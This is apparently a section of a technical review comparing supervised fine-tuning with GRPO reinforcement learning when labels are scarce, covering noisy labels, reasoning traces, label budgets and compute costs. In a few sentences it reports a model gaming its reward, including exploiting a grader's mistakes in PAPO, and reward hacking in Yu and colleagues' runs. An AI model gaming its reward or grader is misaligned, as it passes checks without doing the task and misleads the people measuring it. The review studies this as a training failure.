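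In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute earlier evidence that GRPO tolerates wrong labels. Shao and colleagues had reported a gain of 24.1 points on MATH-500 from training on supposedly wrong labels. Zhu and Kang rechecked those labels and found that at least 16% were correct. Without the correct labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower than when trained on correct ones, and no higher than when rewarded only for answer format.

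Their test on real annotation errors is closer to a small-data project. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They trained several models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Correcting the labels raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points, a gain that few of the algorithmic remedies in this section can be expected to match.

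Changes to GRPO didn't compensate for wrong labels. Zhu and Kang tried five variants with half the mathematics labels wrong, and none consistently beat ordinary GRPO. Two of them used dynamic sampling, which discards groups of answers that all receive the same reward. This removes inactive wrong labels, but active ones produce groups with mixed rewards, which dynamic sampling keeps.

The training reward doesn't reveal wrong labels and may even mislead. In Zhu and Kang's runs, it was 149% higher on wrong labels than on correct ones, because the wrong labels were the base model's own mistakes, which it could easily reproduce. Responses also became 5% to 24% shorter. A more useful sign of a wrong label is that most rollouts for a prompt agree on a different answer. Yang and colleagues replace the label automatically when such a majority is stable and growing. With half the labels wrong, this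 raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive errors and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. With a hundred prompts, a person can check every disagreement, which is safer because the majority may be wrong too.

Wrong labels also harm SFT, which lacks GRPO's partial protection because it trains on every wrong label, even those the model would never have produced. Neither study trained SFT on the same faulty labels, so it is unknown which method they harm more.

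### Answers that run into the token limit

Training needs a maximum response length, and a response that reaches it usually contains no answer for the verifier to find, so it gets zero reward even if its reasoning is sound. If all eight rollouts reach the limit, the group provides no training signal. If only some do, GRPO may favour the others just for being shorter. Responses can grow longer during training because of how the loss averages over tokens, so a limit that was generous at the start may later become too tight.

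DAPO treats the penalty on unfinished responses as noise in the reward. Leaving these responses out of the loss raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. A gradual penalty, which began at 16,384 tokens and reached its maximum at 20,480, later raised it from 38% to 41%. PPO-style methods can instead use a critic to estimate the value of an unfinished response from the point where it stopped, as Shen and colleagues describe, but GRPO has no critic.

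Leaving out unfinished responses is riskier with few prompts, because the longest responses tend to come from the hardest problems. In Bauer and colleagues' graph runs, leaving them out could have removed more than half of the training data. A higher limit keeps those problems but slows every step and needs more memory. The share of responses that reach the limit shows which case applies and is worth tracking for each prompt. SFT avoids the problem during training because the length of every demonstration is known in advance, although an SFT model can still produce responses that exceed the limit when it is used.

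## When does SFT win with scarce data?

In most cases where GRPO beat SFT on small datasets, the SFT examples had only a short label as the target, such as a letter, a name or the corners of a box. In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) used complete written solutions as the targets instead, and SFT beat GRPO with 1,000 to 5,000 examples.

### The same visual questions for both methods

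Yu and colleagues trained four Qwen models that read images and text, using questions from 13 existing collections on subjects such as geometry, charts and school science. GRPO used the questions with answer labels and sampled ten rollouts for each. A correct answer earned 90% of the reward and the right format earned the rest. SFT used solutions written by Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, after rejection sampling had removed the bad ones.

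The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks after training on all the data, which was about 50,000 solutions for SFT and 30,000 questions for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 49.7% | 51.2% |
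| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 55.2% |

SFT beat GRPO by up to two points on the three weaker models and lost by 0.6 points on the strongest. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, matched SFT on the 3-billion-parameter model and beat it by 2.4 points on the strongest, so some of GRPO's deficit comes from using the plain version of the algorithm. Running SFT first improved GRPO's results on every model, but by only one point on the strongest.

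Yu and colleagues then trained on random subsets. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, SFT outperformed GRPO on every model they tested, and SFT on 2,000 examples roughly matched GRPO on 20,000. With 10,000 or more, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or declined. They also ran fewer SFT epochs as the dataset grew, from ten with 5,000 examples to three with 20,000, which may explain part of the levelling off.

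GRPO didn't lose to SFT on 2,000 questions for lack of training. According to the paper's appendix, GRPO ran for 200 steps at every dataset size. On 2,000 questions that comes to 51 passes and about a million rollouts, against ten passes and roughly 156 updates for SFT. The main GRPO runs used different settings, with two passes over the data in batches of 512 questions. Those settings would have given only about eight batches on 2,000 questions, far too few to learn much.

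GRPO training may have run for too long. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on 5,000 or 10,000 questions, the reward rose steadily, but accuracy on We-Math, one of the four benchmarks, rose at first and later fell. Yu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. Ordinary overfitting seems a simpler explanation, because 200 steps make about 20 passes over 5,000 questions, and a model can learn the answers to those questions without reasoning any better. The risk of overfitting is greater with 2,000 questions. If the reported scores come from the end of training, stopping earlier might have narrowed SFT's lead. Models that had SFT before GRPO earned less reward in training than models trained with GRPO alone, but generally did better on the tests.

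The larger problem with the comparison is that only SFT received reasoning from other models, though both methods drew on the same questions. Both teachers were more capable than the three weaker students. SFT lost its lead when the student was the strongest model, which was itself one of the teachers. Chaudhry found that SFT on a model's own correct rollouts performed worse than GRPO, which also suggests that SFT's advantage here came largely from the teachers.

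Yu and colleagues offer another explanation, that weak models answer most questions wrongly and so give GRPO little to learn from. But a model that solved every question 30% of the time would still produce a mixture of right and wrong answers in 97% of groups of ten. Their explanation therefore works only if the weak models' successes were concentrated on a few questions. Counting the zero-signal groups, where the answers are all right or all wrong, would test this. Whatever the cause, the result is useful to a team with a few thousand answer labels, since a larger open model can write the solutions without taking up expert time.

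The transfer tests don't support the view that SFT only memorises. On text-only benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better after SFT than after GRPO, although all the training questions were visual. On five visual benchmarks that need little reasoning, scores after SFT and GRPO were usually within two points of each other. For the strongest model, both methods lowered the average, from 69.3 to 67.4 with SFT and 67.1 with GRPO. The source of the solutions mattered more than the choice of method. SFT caused larger losses when the solutions came from a different collection, whose style was further from the Qwen models' own. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's outputs.

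### A thousand reasoning traces from a strong teacher

SFT's largest gains from small datasets have come from training on long reasoning traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 of the 30 problems to 15. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) trained the same model on 817 problems and reached 57.1%. It measured the model at 16.5% before fine-tuning, about ten points lower than *s1* did, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

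Both datasets were selected from much larger pools, which a team with only a few hundred questions doesn't have. Muennighoff and colleagues generated traces for 59,000 questions, discarded those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and sampled a thousand of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Training on a thousand questions chosen at random gave 36.7% on AIME 2024, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, only one problem more than the selected thousand. Ye and colleagues filtered their 817 problems from tens of millions. In a separate test with 500 problems per set, replacing easy problems with past AIME problems raised the AIME 2024 score by 16 points.

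Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, did not select their training examples. They collected one DeepSeek-R1 response to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and kept every response, including the wrong ones. They then ran SFT for five epochs on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the result with three models that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

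| Training | Questions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.8% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 48.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 48.4% |

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the question counts are not directly comparable, because each SFT example includes a teacher's output. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a much larger model that learned to reason through GRPO, so SFT passed on the results of an expensive reinforcement-learning run. The table shows that copying those results can be better than starting a new run, but it doesn't show how GRPO would do on the same 920 problems.

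A smaller model gave the opposite result. In *LIMR*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the published *s1* and *LIMO* data. Its average over three mathematics benchmarks was 40.5% before training, 38.0% after SFT on *s1* and 45.7% after SFT on *LIMO*. After reinforcement learning with PPO on 1,389 problems with answer labels, the average was 58.1%. Choosing those problems required a full training run on 8,523 problems, but the same method also beat both SFT runs with 1,389 random problems, at 49.4%.

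Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes better use of small datasets on small models, whereas Yu and colleagues found that SFT does. The difference may come from the teacher models. Yu and colleagues' solutions came from the Qwen2.5-VL family, while the *s1* and *LIMO* traces came largely from much stronger reasoning models and may have been too hard for a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce after a thousand examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also solve half of MATH500 already, so reinforcement learning had many correct answers to reward.

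Too little training is another possible reason for SFT's poor results. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of updates at 51,200 and varied how many different traces the model saw. They averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

| Passes × traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
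| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 × 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For Olmo3-7B, training on 400 traces 128 times was more than twice as effective as training on 51,200 traces once. The learning rate can't explain this, since the researchers had tuned it for the single pass. Much of the gain came from finishing answers. The model completed only 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit after one pass, but about 89% after 32 passes. The best number of passes depends on the model, as the decline of Qwen3-4B shows. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend stopping once the model predicts nearly every token of the training traces correctly, even though the loss on held-out traces is already rising.

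An SFT baseline trained for one to three passes over a small set of traces may be badly undertrained. This applies to long reasoning and may not hold for short labels.

The traces don't need to be correct. A grader judged only 53.6% of the *s1* solutions to be right. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 after training on 400 traces with wrong final answers, compared with 37.3% after training on 400 correct ones. They suggest that the wrong traces came from harder problems. In *LIMO*, the clarity of the reasoning mattered more. Training on the best-organised solutions to 500 problems gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. The model seems to learn habits from the traces, such as checking steps and trying alternatives, and to rely on its own knowledge for the mathematics.

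### Extraction and fixed formats

SFT can also win without reasoning traces if the label is long and every part of it matters. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, gave models two accounts of the same event or topic and asked them to copy out the statements that agree, those that conflict and those that appear in only one. Both methods used LoRA and the same 16,916 training pairs. SFT trained the models to imitate the correct lists. GRPO sampled eight rollouts per prompt, and 90% of its reward was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

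| Model | Conflicts: prompting | Conflicts: GRPO | Conflicts: SFT | Unique to A: prompting | Unique to A: GRPO | Unique to A: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 | 5.5 | 34.0 | 14.2 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.7 | 33.9 | 48.4 | 46.0 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 39.5 | 50.8 | 63.7 | 74.6 | 79.3 |

GRPO improved every model, but SFT beat it throughout, including on a Llama model. SFT's lead on conflicts narrowed from 28.5 points to 11.4 as the models grew, similar to the narrowing between weak and strong models in Yu and colleagues' study.

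Hossain and Karmaker think GRPO did worse because one score for a whole list gives little guidance about individual items. Suppose the correct list has eight pairs of statements, and one rollout misses the first pair while another misses the last. Both score 0.93 and get the same advantage, although they need different corrections. The SFT target contains all eight pairs, so training on it corrects each omission directly. In multiple-choice tasks, where the label is a single letter, SFT doesn't have this benefit.

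The study also measured how much data SFT needs. After SFT on a quarter of the training pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 57.8 on agreements and 47.9 on conflicts, close to its results with all of them. Both scores beat GRPO's 55.6 and 39.5 with the full set. But a quarter is still about 4,200 pairs, and the study didn't run GRPO on the smaller sets. Three language models produced and checked the labels, so few teams would have to write that many by hand.

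GRPO can beat SFT even when the output format is fixed. *RL-Struct* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to produce reliably structured output. GRPO reached 89.7% structural accuracy, against 82.5% for direct preference optimisation, which itself beat SFT. A program can check whether an output follows a required structure, so it can score as many outputs as training needs without any labels. By contrast, checking whether a model has correctly identified conflicting statements in two news reports requires a label for each pair of reports.

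*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports that GRPO added little after SFT had taught the model to answer with citations in a set format. Citation quality was already nearly perfect, so there was almost no reward left to gain. The paper also lists a strong KL penalty and a short GRPO run among the possible causes, and it doesn't generalise from the result.

### When the model almost never succeeds

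Demonstrations can teach a model even when its own rollouts almost always fail. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) found that, in programming languages with little public code, most of the base model's programs contained syntax errors. Their rewards were all close to zero, so GRPO made no progress. After SFT, the programs ran and some passed more tests than others, so GRPO could then improve their logic.

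A classification task showed the same dependence. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) trained models to recognise propaganda in memes and measured macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over all classes. On the ArMeme dataset, GRPO alone scored 0.332, the best SFT model 0.54, and SFT followed by GRPO 0.597. On these results, SFT is the better choice for a team that can run only one of the two methods.

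Very little SFT may be enough to get GRPO started. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), GRPO alone reached 35.0% accuracy, while GRPO after SFT on just eight examples reached 69.3%, even though those examples had the form of reasoning but corrupted content. Across all the paper's settings, accuracy after SFT did not significantly predict accuracy after GRPO. SFT mainly had to teach the form of an answer. The brief SFT that Lin and colleagues ran before GRPO used more data, covering up to 1,280 demonstrations in ten steps at a batch size of 128.

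These results are strong evidence against using GRPO alone on a model that nearly always fails, but weaker evidence for using SFT alone, since combining the two usually did best. A few well-made demonstrations may be more useful as a starting point for GRPO than as the only training data.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

Demonstrations can also hold knowledge that won't fit into an answer label. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) trained a model to write structured code skeletons that need specialist knowledge. The model had to get that knowledge from the demonstrations, and GRPO refined how the model used it. GRPO helped most after 8 to 10 epochs of SFT. After fewer epochs, GRPO still improved the model, but the final results were worse. After 12, the model had reached its best score from SFT alone, and GRPO hardly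 changed it, apparently because the outputs no longer varied enough.

A few hundred demonstrations can supply particular facts, but they can't replace pre-training in a whole subject. Ye and colleagues trained two models with the same number of parameters on the 817 *LIMO* examples. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was pre-trained on much better mathematical text, scored 57.1% and 94.8%. Small sets of traces work on a well-prepared model because most of the ability is already there, and training on one problem works for much the same reason.

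When a model lacks knowledge, SFT has the advantage over GRPO only if the demonstrations contain that knowledge. A hundred worked tax cases that all use the same five rules could teach the model those rules. If each case used a different rule, the model might learn all hundred and still fail on the next case if it needs another rule. Giving the model the rule book in its prompt would be worth trying before SFT or GRPO.

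### When reasoning adds little

GRPO may help less where reasoning doesn't improve results, as on LogiQA. In Hossain and Karmaker's pilot study, the models' built-in reasoning modes produced very long traces but didn't improve the extractions. Prompting Qwen3-8B to reason step by step raised its score on conflicts from 18.5 to 22.7 but cut its score on statements unique to the first account from 63.7 to 22.7.

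The evidence for this condition is thin, and the banner photographs are a clear exception because GRPO won there even though its model hardly needed to reason at test time. Comparing the untrained model's accuracy with and without a reasoning prompt takes minutes and suggests which method to try first, but it can't settle the choice.

### Without a reliable verifier

SFT can learn from an expert's letters to patients even if no program can check whether a new letter is good. GRPO would need a grader, and the model could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, as a model did in *PAPO*.

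One substitute for labels is to reward the answer most rollouts agree on. The meme study used this reward after supervised training. Macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.612 on ArMeme but fell by one point on a second dataset, FHM. The paper suggests that this reward works better when the unlabelled data resemble the test data and the classes are varied enough to keep the model from drifting towards the most common one.

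None of these studies gradually weakened a verifier to find the point where SFT becomes the better choice. The case for SFT here rests on GRPO's known failures and assumes that the demonstrations are good. A team that can't judge the model's answers may also have trouble checking the demonstrations.

### When computing time is the limit

SFT usually takes much less compute. In the extraction study, three epochs of SFT took about 11 hours on one H100 GPU, while three epochs of GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, roughly 15 to 29 times as many GPU-hours. Training on the *s1* data took seven GPU-hours. Critique fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on one problem in a small fraction of the training time.

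These figures exclude the work of training the teacher model, Gemini or DeepSeek-R1, and the large job of generating and screening 59,000 traces to select a thousand. The saving applies to teams that can download traces or buy them cheaply. It shrinks if the model has to generate its own training text, and in Chaudhry's runs on easy problems, GRPO took less training time than SFT.

SFT's lower cost doesn't guarantee a better model for the same money. When Chu and colleagues gave both methods equal computing budgets, SFT still did worse after the task's rules changed. A tight budget favours SFT most clearly when the team can't afford enough rollouts for GRPO to make progress at all.

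### How strong the case is for each condition

| Condition | Why it favours SFT | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model can write good reasoning traces | Traces show ways of working that the base model would rarely find by sampling | Strong for large gains from about 1,000 traces on 32B models; mixed for beating reinforcement learning on small models |
| The answer is long and each part counts, as in extraction | The label corrects every item, while the reward is one number for the whole answer | Moderate: one study with four models, though not with scarce labels |
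| The base model almost never succeeds | Demonstrations provide a gradient when every rollout fails | Strong for SFT before GRPO; moderate for SFT alone |
| The model lacks knowledge that the demonstrations contain | An answer label is too small to hold a rule or technique | Moderate: a clear mechanism but few direct comparisons |
| Reasoning doesn't improve the answers | GRPO has less behaviour to improve | Weak: LogiQA and extraction support it, the banner test contradicts it |
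| No reliable verifier exists | SFT needs no reward that training could exploit | Strong for GRPO's failures; indirect for SFT's advantage |
| Computing time is short | SFT doesn't have to generate rollouts | Strong for lower training cost when traces already exist; weak for better results at equal cost |

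## How should a small labelling budget be spent?

A team with few labels can run SFT first and GRPO afterwards, an order that also did well on vision-language models. A team that does this must decide how to split its budget between demonstrations and answer labels. A demonstration can serve both stages, because it contains an answer label.

### What a short SFT stage does for GRPO

A rollout earns a reward only if its answer is correct and the verifier can extract it. Suppose a model gets the right answer 30% of the time but uses the required format only 5% of the time. If the two are independent, 1.5% of rollouts earn a reward and about 11% of groups of eight provide a training signal. If SFT raises the rate of correct formatting to 95% without improving the arithmetic, 28.5% of rollouts earn a reward and 93% of groups provide a signal.

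*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, likewise describes the purpose of SFT as making the model's attempts well-formed enough to grade. The guide recommends moving on to reinforcement learning when the SFT loss flattens. In its example, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307, and the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. SFT is also a quick test of the data and training code, since a fault that shows up early in an SFT loss curve can stay hidden for hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

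Teaching the required form may take very few demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, OLMo-2-1B was fine-tuned on eight single sums set out in the required layout but with random results, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO, it solved 69.3% of test problems, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. It solved 60.9% when the eight sums were correct, and 60.7% when nearly 7,000 correct GSM8K solutions replaced them. Wrong sums are unlikely to raise accuracy by eight points over correct ones, so much of that difference is probably chance. But nearly all the sets of sums, which ranged from 8 to 256 examples, led to better results than the worked solutions did.

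GRPO still used all 7,473 answer labels in that study, so only the demonstrations were scarce. Eight arithmetic demonstrations also can't teach a model knowledge it lacks. *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a small SFT stage on patients' health records to add medical knowledge as well as structure. A language model could write some of the SFT examples, because GRPO later refined the reasoning.

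### When SFT goes on too long

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 epochs, then ran GRPO from each checkpoint. The longer SFT run cut the entropy of the model's next-token predictions from 0.184 to 0.024. The 32-epoch model scored higher than the 2-epoch model before GRPO, averaging 10.0 against 9.1 over mathematics and general tests, but lower afterwards, at 14.9 against 17.0.

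Single-attempt accuracy would have selected the wrong checkpoint here, as it would have for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems. On MATH-500, the model trained for 32 epochs solved 15.8% of problems in one attempt and the other solved 15.2%, but with several attempts per problem they solved 27.0% and 30.5%. *Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@8 to judge its SFT stage because earlier work found that it predicts performance after reinforcement learning better than single-attempt accuracy does.

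The best length for SFT depends on whether GRPO follows. Kopiczko and colleagues got their best SFT results from dozens of passes over a few hundred or a few thousand traces, but that much repetition might prepare a model poorly for GRPO. A team that has already overtrained its model can recover some of the lost performance without more labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of a model trained for 32 epochs with those of the base model. This raised the score after GRPO from 14.9 to 17.0, which matched the score of the model trained for 2 epochs.

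*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a stronger SFT checkpoint can end up worse than a weaker one after the same reinforcement learning. It attributes this to the difference between the demonstrations and the text the model writes during reinforcement learning. Reweighting the SFT loss to correct for that difference raised pass@8 on AIME 2025 by up to 30 percentage points.

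A strong SFT checkpoint can help reinforcement learning, though. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the researchers used one to cut reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50, with a higher learning rate. They also compared the whole pipeline with two methods that mix demonstrations into reinforcement learning. The shortened pipeline took about half the computation of the one that needed less, and it did better on mathematics.

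### Dividing a fixed number of labels

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between SFT and a second stage of training on preference data. They tested five splits, from no SFT to only SFT, on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, giving preference data a larger share improved results. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

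Leaving out SFT worked badly in mathematics. The base model often replied with a bare answer, and preference training made it ramble without teaching it the required format. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on SFT first improved GSM8K results by 15–20%.

The finding about small budgets is weak evidence against GRPO because the second stage used DPO or a similar method, KTO. Both train on stored responses that someone has already judged, and the model went over them only twice, whereas GRPO reuses each label on new attempts. The finding that some SFT is needed is more likely to apply to GRPO, which also stalls when the base model's answers are in the wrong form.

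Raghavendra and colleagues also used different prompts for the two stages, because reusing them had hurt performance in early trials. If the same is true of GRPO, a demonstration used in both stages is worth less than two separate labels. Nobody has tested this directly with GRPO on a small dataset.

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, extended the experiment to GRPO and to models of up to 14 billion parameters. They used the same four tasks and five splits, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. Most runs used DPO, and the GRPO runs used only Llama models, with four rollouts per prompt. Instead of looking for one best split, they looked for all splits that came close to it. If $P(r)$ is the score when a share $r$ of the budget goes to SFT, the near-optimal splits for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ are

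$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\Big\{r:\;P(r)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'}P(r')\Big\}$$

Splits of the budget that scored within 10% of the best one covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks in the DPO runs. The GRPO results showed the same pattern with more noise. However, a 10% tolerance is generous. If the best split gives an accuracy of 70%, one that gives 63% still counts, and seven points is more than many of the gaps between GRPO and SFT. The range also looks wide when training hardly helps, as with Qwen2.5-7B on helpfulness, because every split then gives about the same score.

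The main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000 examples because the results were noisy and the ranking of the splits changed from one budget to the next. An appendix covers budgets from 1,000 upwards for Llama with DPO, where the general pattern held but was weaker, especially for instruction following. For budgets of about 1,000, the paper relies on the earlier finding that SFT alone does best and recommends testing the splits directly. Its evidence for a wide choice of splits therefore doesn't apply to a team with a few hundred labels.

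Wang, Verma and colleagues priced a preference label at $0.001 and a demonstration at one, two, five or ten times as much. As demonstrations became more expensive, the range of near-optimal splits generally widened, so the choice of split mattered less, though these runs used DPO, not GRPO. The range narrowed sharply when they measured the budget in GPU time; DPO needs two to three times as much of it as SFT. On mathematics, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model then had a single near-optimal split, even with a tolerance of 10%. GRPO also has to generate rollouts, so its split may matter even more when computing time is short.

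The study also proposes choosing a split by testing all five on the smallest model in a family, then using the middle of that model's near-optimal range for the larger model. This came within 5% of the larger model's best score in 94.3% of cases. The method saves computing time but not labels, because testing every split of a 1,000-label budget takes 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 labels for the second stage, twice the original budget.

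### Which prompts should get which label?

Choosing the right type of label for each problem may matter more than how the budget is split between SFT and GRPO overall. He et al. start with answer labels for every problem and sample 64 attempts at each from a small model. They first run SFT on written solutions to the problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time. They then run SFT on harder problems, using a teacher model's solutions that the teacher has rewritten to fill gaps and remove steps of little value. Next, they run GRPO on problems with at least one correct rollout. When every rollout fails, the teacher finds the first mistake in one of them and writes a correction, which becomes SFT data for the next round.

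The full method needs a strong teacher, but a team that pays experts could follow the same order. It would buy answer labels first, find the problems the model never solves, and pay for worked solutions only to those. GRPO already gets a training signal from a prompt that the model solves 30% of the time, even without a worked solution.

Hard prompts can also be the best ones to label for GRPO. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) found in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* that training on the 10% of examples the base model failed most often brought gains of up to 47%, against 3–15% for easy ones. The model soon solved the easy examples every time, but continued to have a mixture of successes and failures on the hard ones. This is a stronger recommendation than Bauer and colleagues' preference for mixed-difficulty sets, and the approach fails if the model never solves the hard examples. Measuring how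 often a model fails also requires the answers, so a team without them could use disagreement among rollouts as a rough guide.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, choose which answers to buy while GRPO is running. A label is most useful where rewarding the majority answer instead would push the model in the wrong direction, so they measure the distance between the advantages $A$ from the true label and the advantages $\tilde A$ from the majority vote:

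$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

Suppose four of eight rollouts for the pencil problem end in 89, two in the correct 79, and two in other numbers. The majority vote gives the rollouts ending in 89 an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The true label gives the two correct rollouts +1.73 and the rest −0.58, so the distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.0. If no rollout had ended in 79, the true advantages would all be zero and the distance would be 2.8. If the majority had been right, the distance would be zero. A label is therefore more useful when the model sometimes gives the correct answer but gives a particular wrong answer more often.

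The distance can't be calculated without the true label, so two small classifiers estimate it from the rollouts. Prompts with a trustworthy majority answer keep that answer as their label, those with the largest estimated distance get a true label, and the trainer drops the rest. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Answer labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
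|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| None, majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by the classifiers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random 20% of the prompts was barely better than labelling none, because wrong majority votes on the rest made training collapse. Training only on the labelled prompts worked better than adding those votes. This suggests that a team with a hundred labels and thousands of unlabelled prompts should be wary of using the model's most common answers as the missing labels. The classifiers may be hard to train on a hundred labels, since the problems came from DAPO's collection of 17,000. An annotator would also have to supply answers during the training run.

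### Practice before any labels

For some tasks, a model can practise usefully before anyone writes a question. In *EnvLunch*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models to work with databases. They ran random sequences of valid operations and showed the model only the final result, and the model had to explore the database and find a query that produced the same result. The verifier ran the query on altered copies of the database, with 30% of the rows deleted from all but the smallest tables, so that the model couldn't pass by just printing the result. Training with these copies raised accuracy on held-out practice tasks from 28.1% to 46.1%, while training without them lowered it to 16.8%.

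The researchers then ran GRPO on labelled data-analysis tasks, starting from either the practised model or the original one. Practice raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 percentage points for a 9-billion-parameter model and 9.6 for a 4-billion-parameter one, across all label budgets and six benchmarks. The original model generally needed 8 to 32 times as many labelled examples to match the practised model's score at its smallest label budget, usually 16 examples, and on one benchmark it never matched that score.

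The form of training mattered too. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same practice tasks left both models worse than no practice. GRPO on questions that the models wrote and answered themselves helped less than the random queries, and two of its three versions didn't improve the larger model. On seven less similar benchmarks, the average gain from practice fell to 5.5 points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller one. The method also needs an environment where a program can run and compare actions. A company with a large database and few labelled questions has one, but a law firm with a hundred annotated contracts probably doesn't.

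### A worked budget

Both budget studies leave computing costs out of their main budgets because SFT and DPO need so little computing. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 examples in about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, which is about 0.02 cents per example. They cite a price of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example. GRPO can be expensive even on a small dataset because its computing cost depends mainly on the number of rollouts.

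The practice stage in *EnvLunch* gives a realistic size for a GRPO run. It scored 12,800 rollouts and took about four hours on one machine for the 9-billion-parameter model. Assuming eight GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, the run costs $80. Allow one GPU-hour, or $2.50, for SFT, which is enough for many passes over a hundred short demonstrations. If $d$ is the price of a demonstration, $a$ the price of an answer label, $c$ the price of a GPU-hour and $H$ the number of GPU-hours, GRPO becomes cheaper than SFT above

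$$n^*=\frac{c\,(H_{\text{GRPO}}-H_{\text{SFT}})}{d-a}$$

examples. The prices for experts in the next table are assumptions, and the other label prices follow Raghavendra and colleagues.

| Source of labels | Demonstration | Answer label | SFT, 100 examples | GRPO, 100 examples | GRPO cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, quick to give the answer | $40 | $10 | $4,002.50 | $1,080 | 3 examples |
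| Expert, must solve the problem first | $40 | $35 | $4,002.50 | $3,580 | 16 examples |
| Paid annotators | $1 | $0.50 | $102.50 | $130 | about 155 examples |
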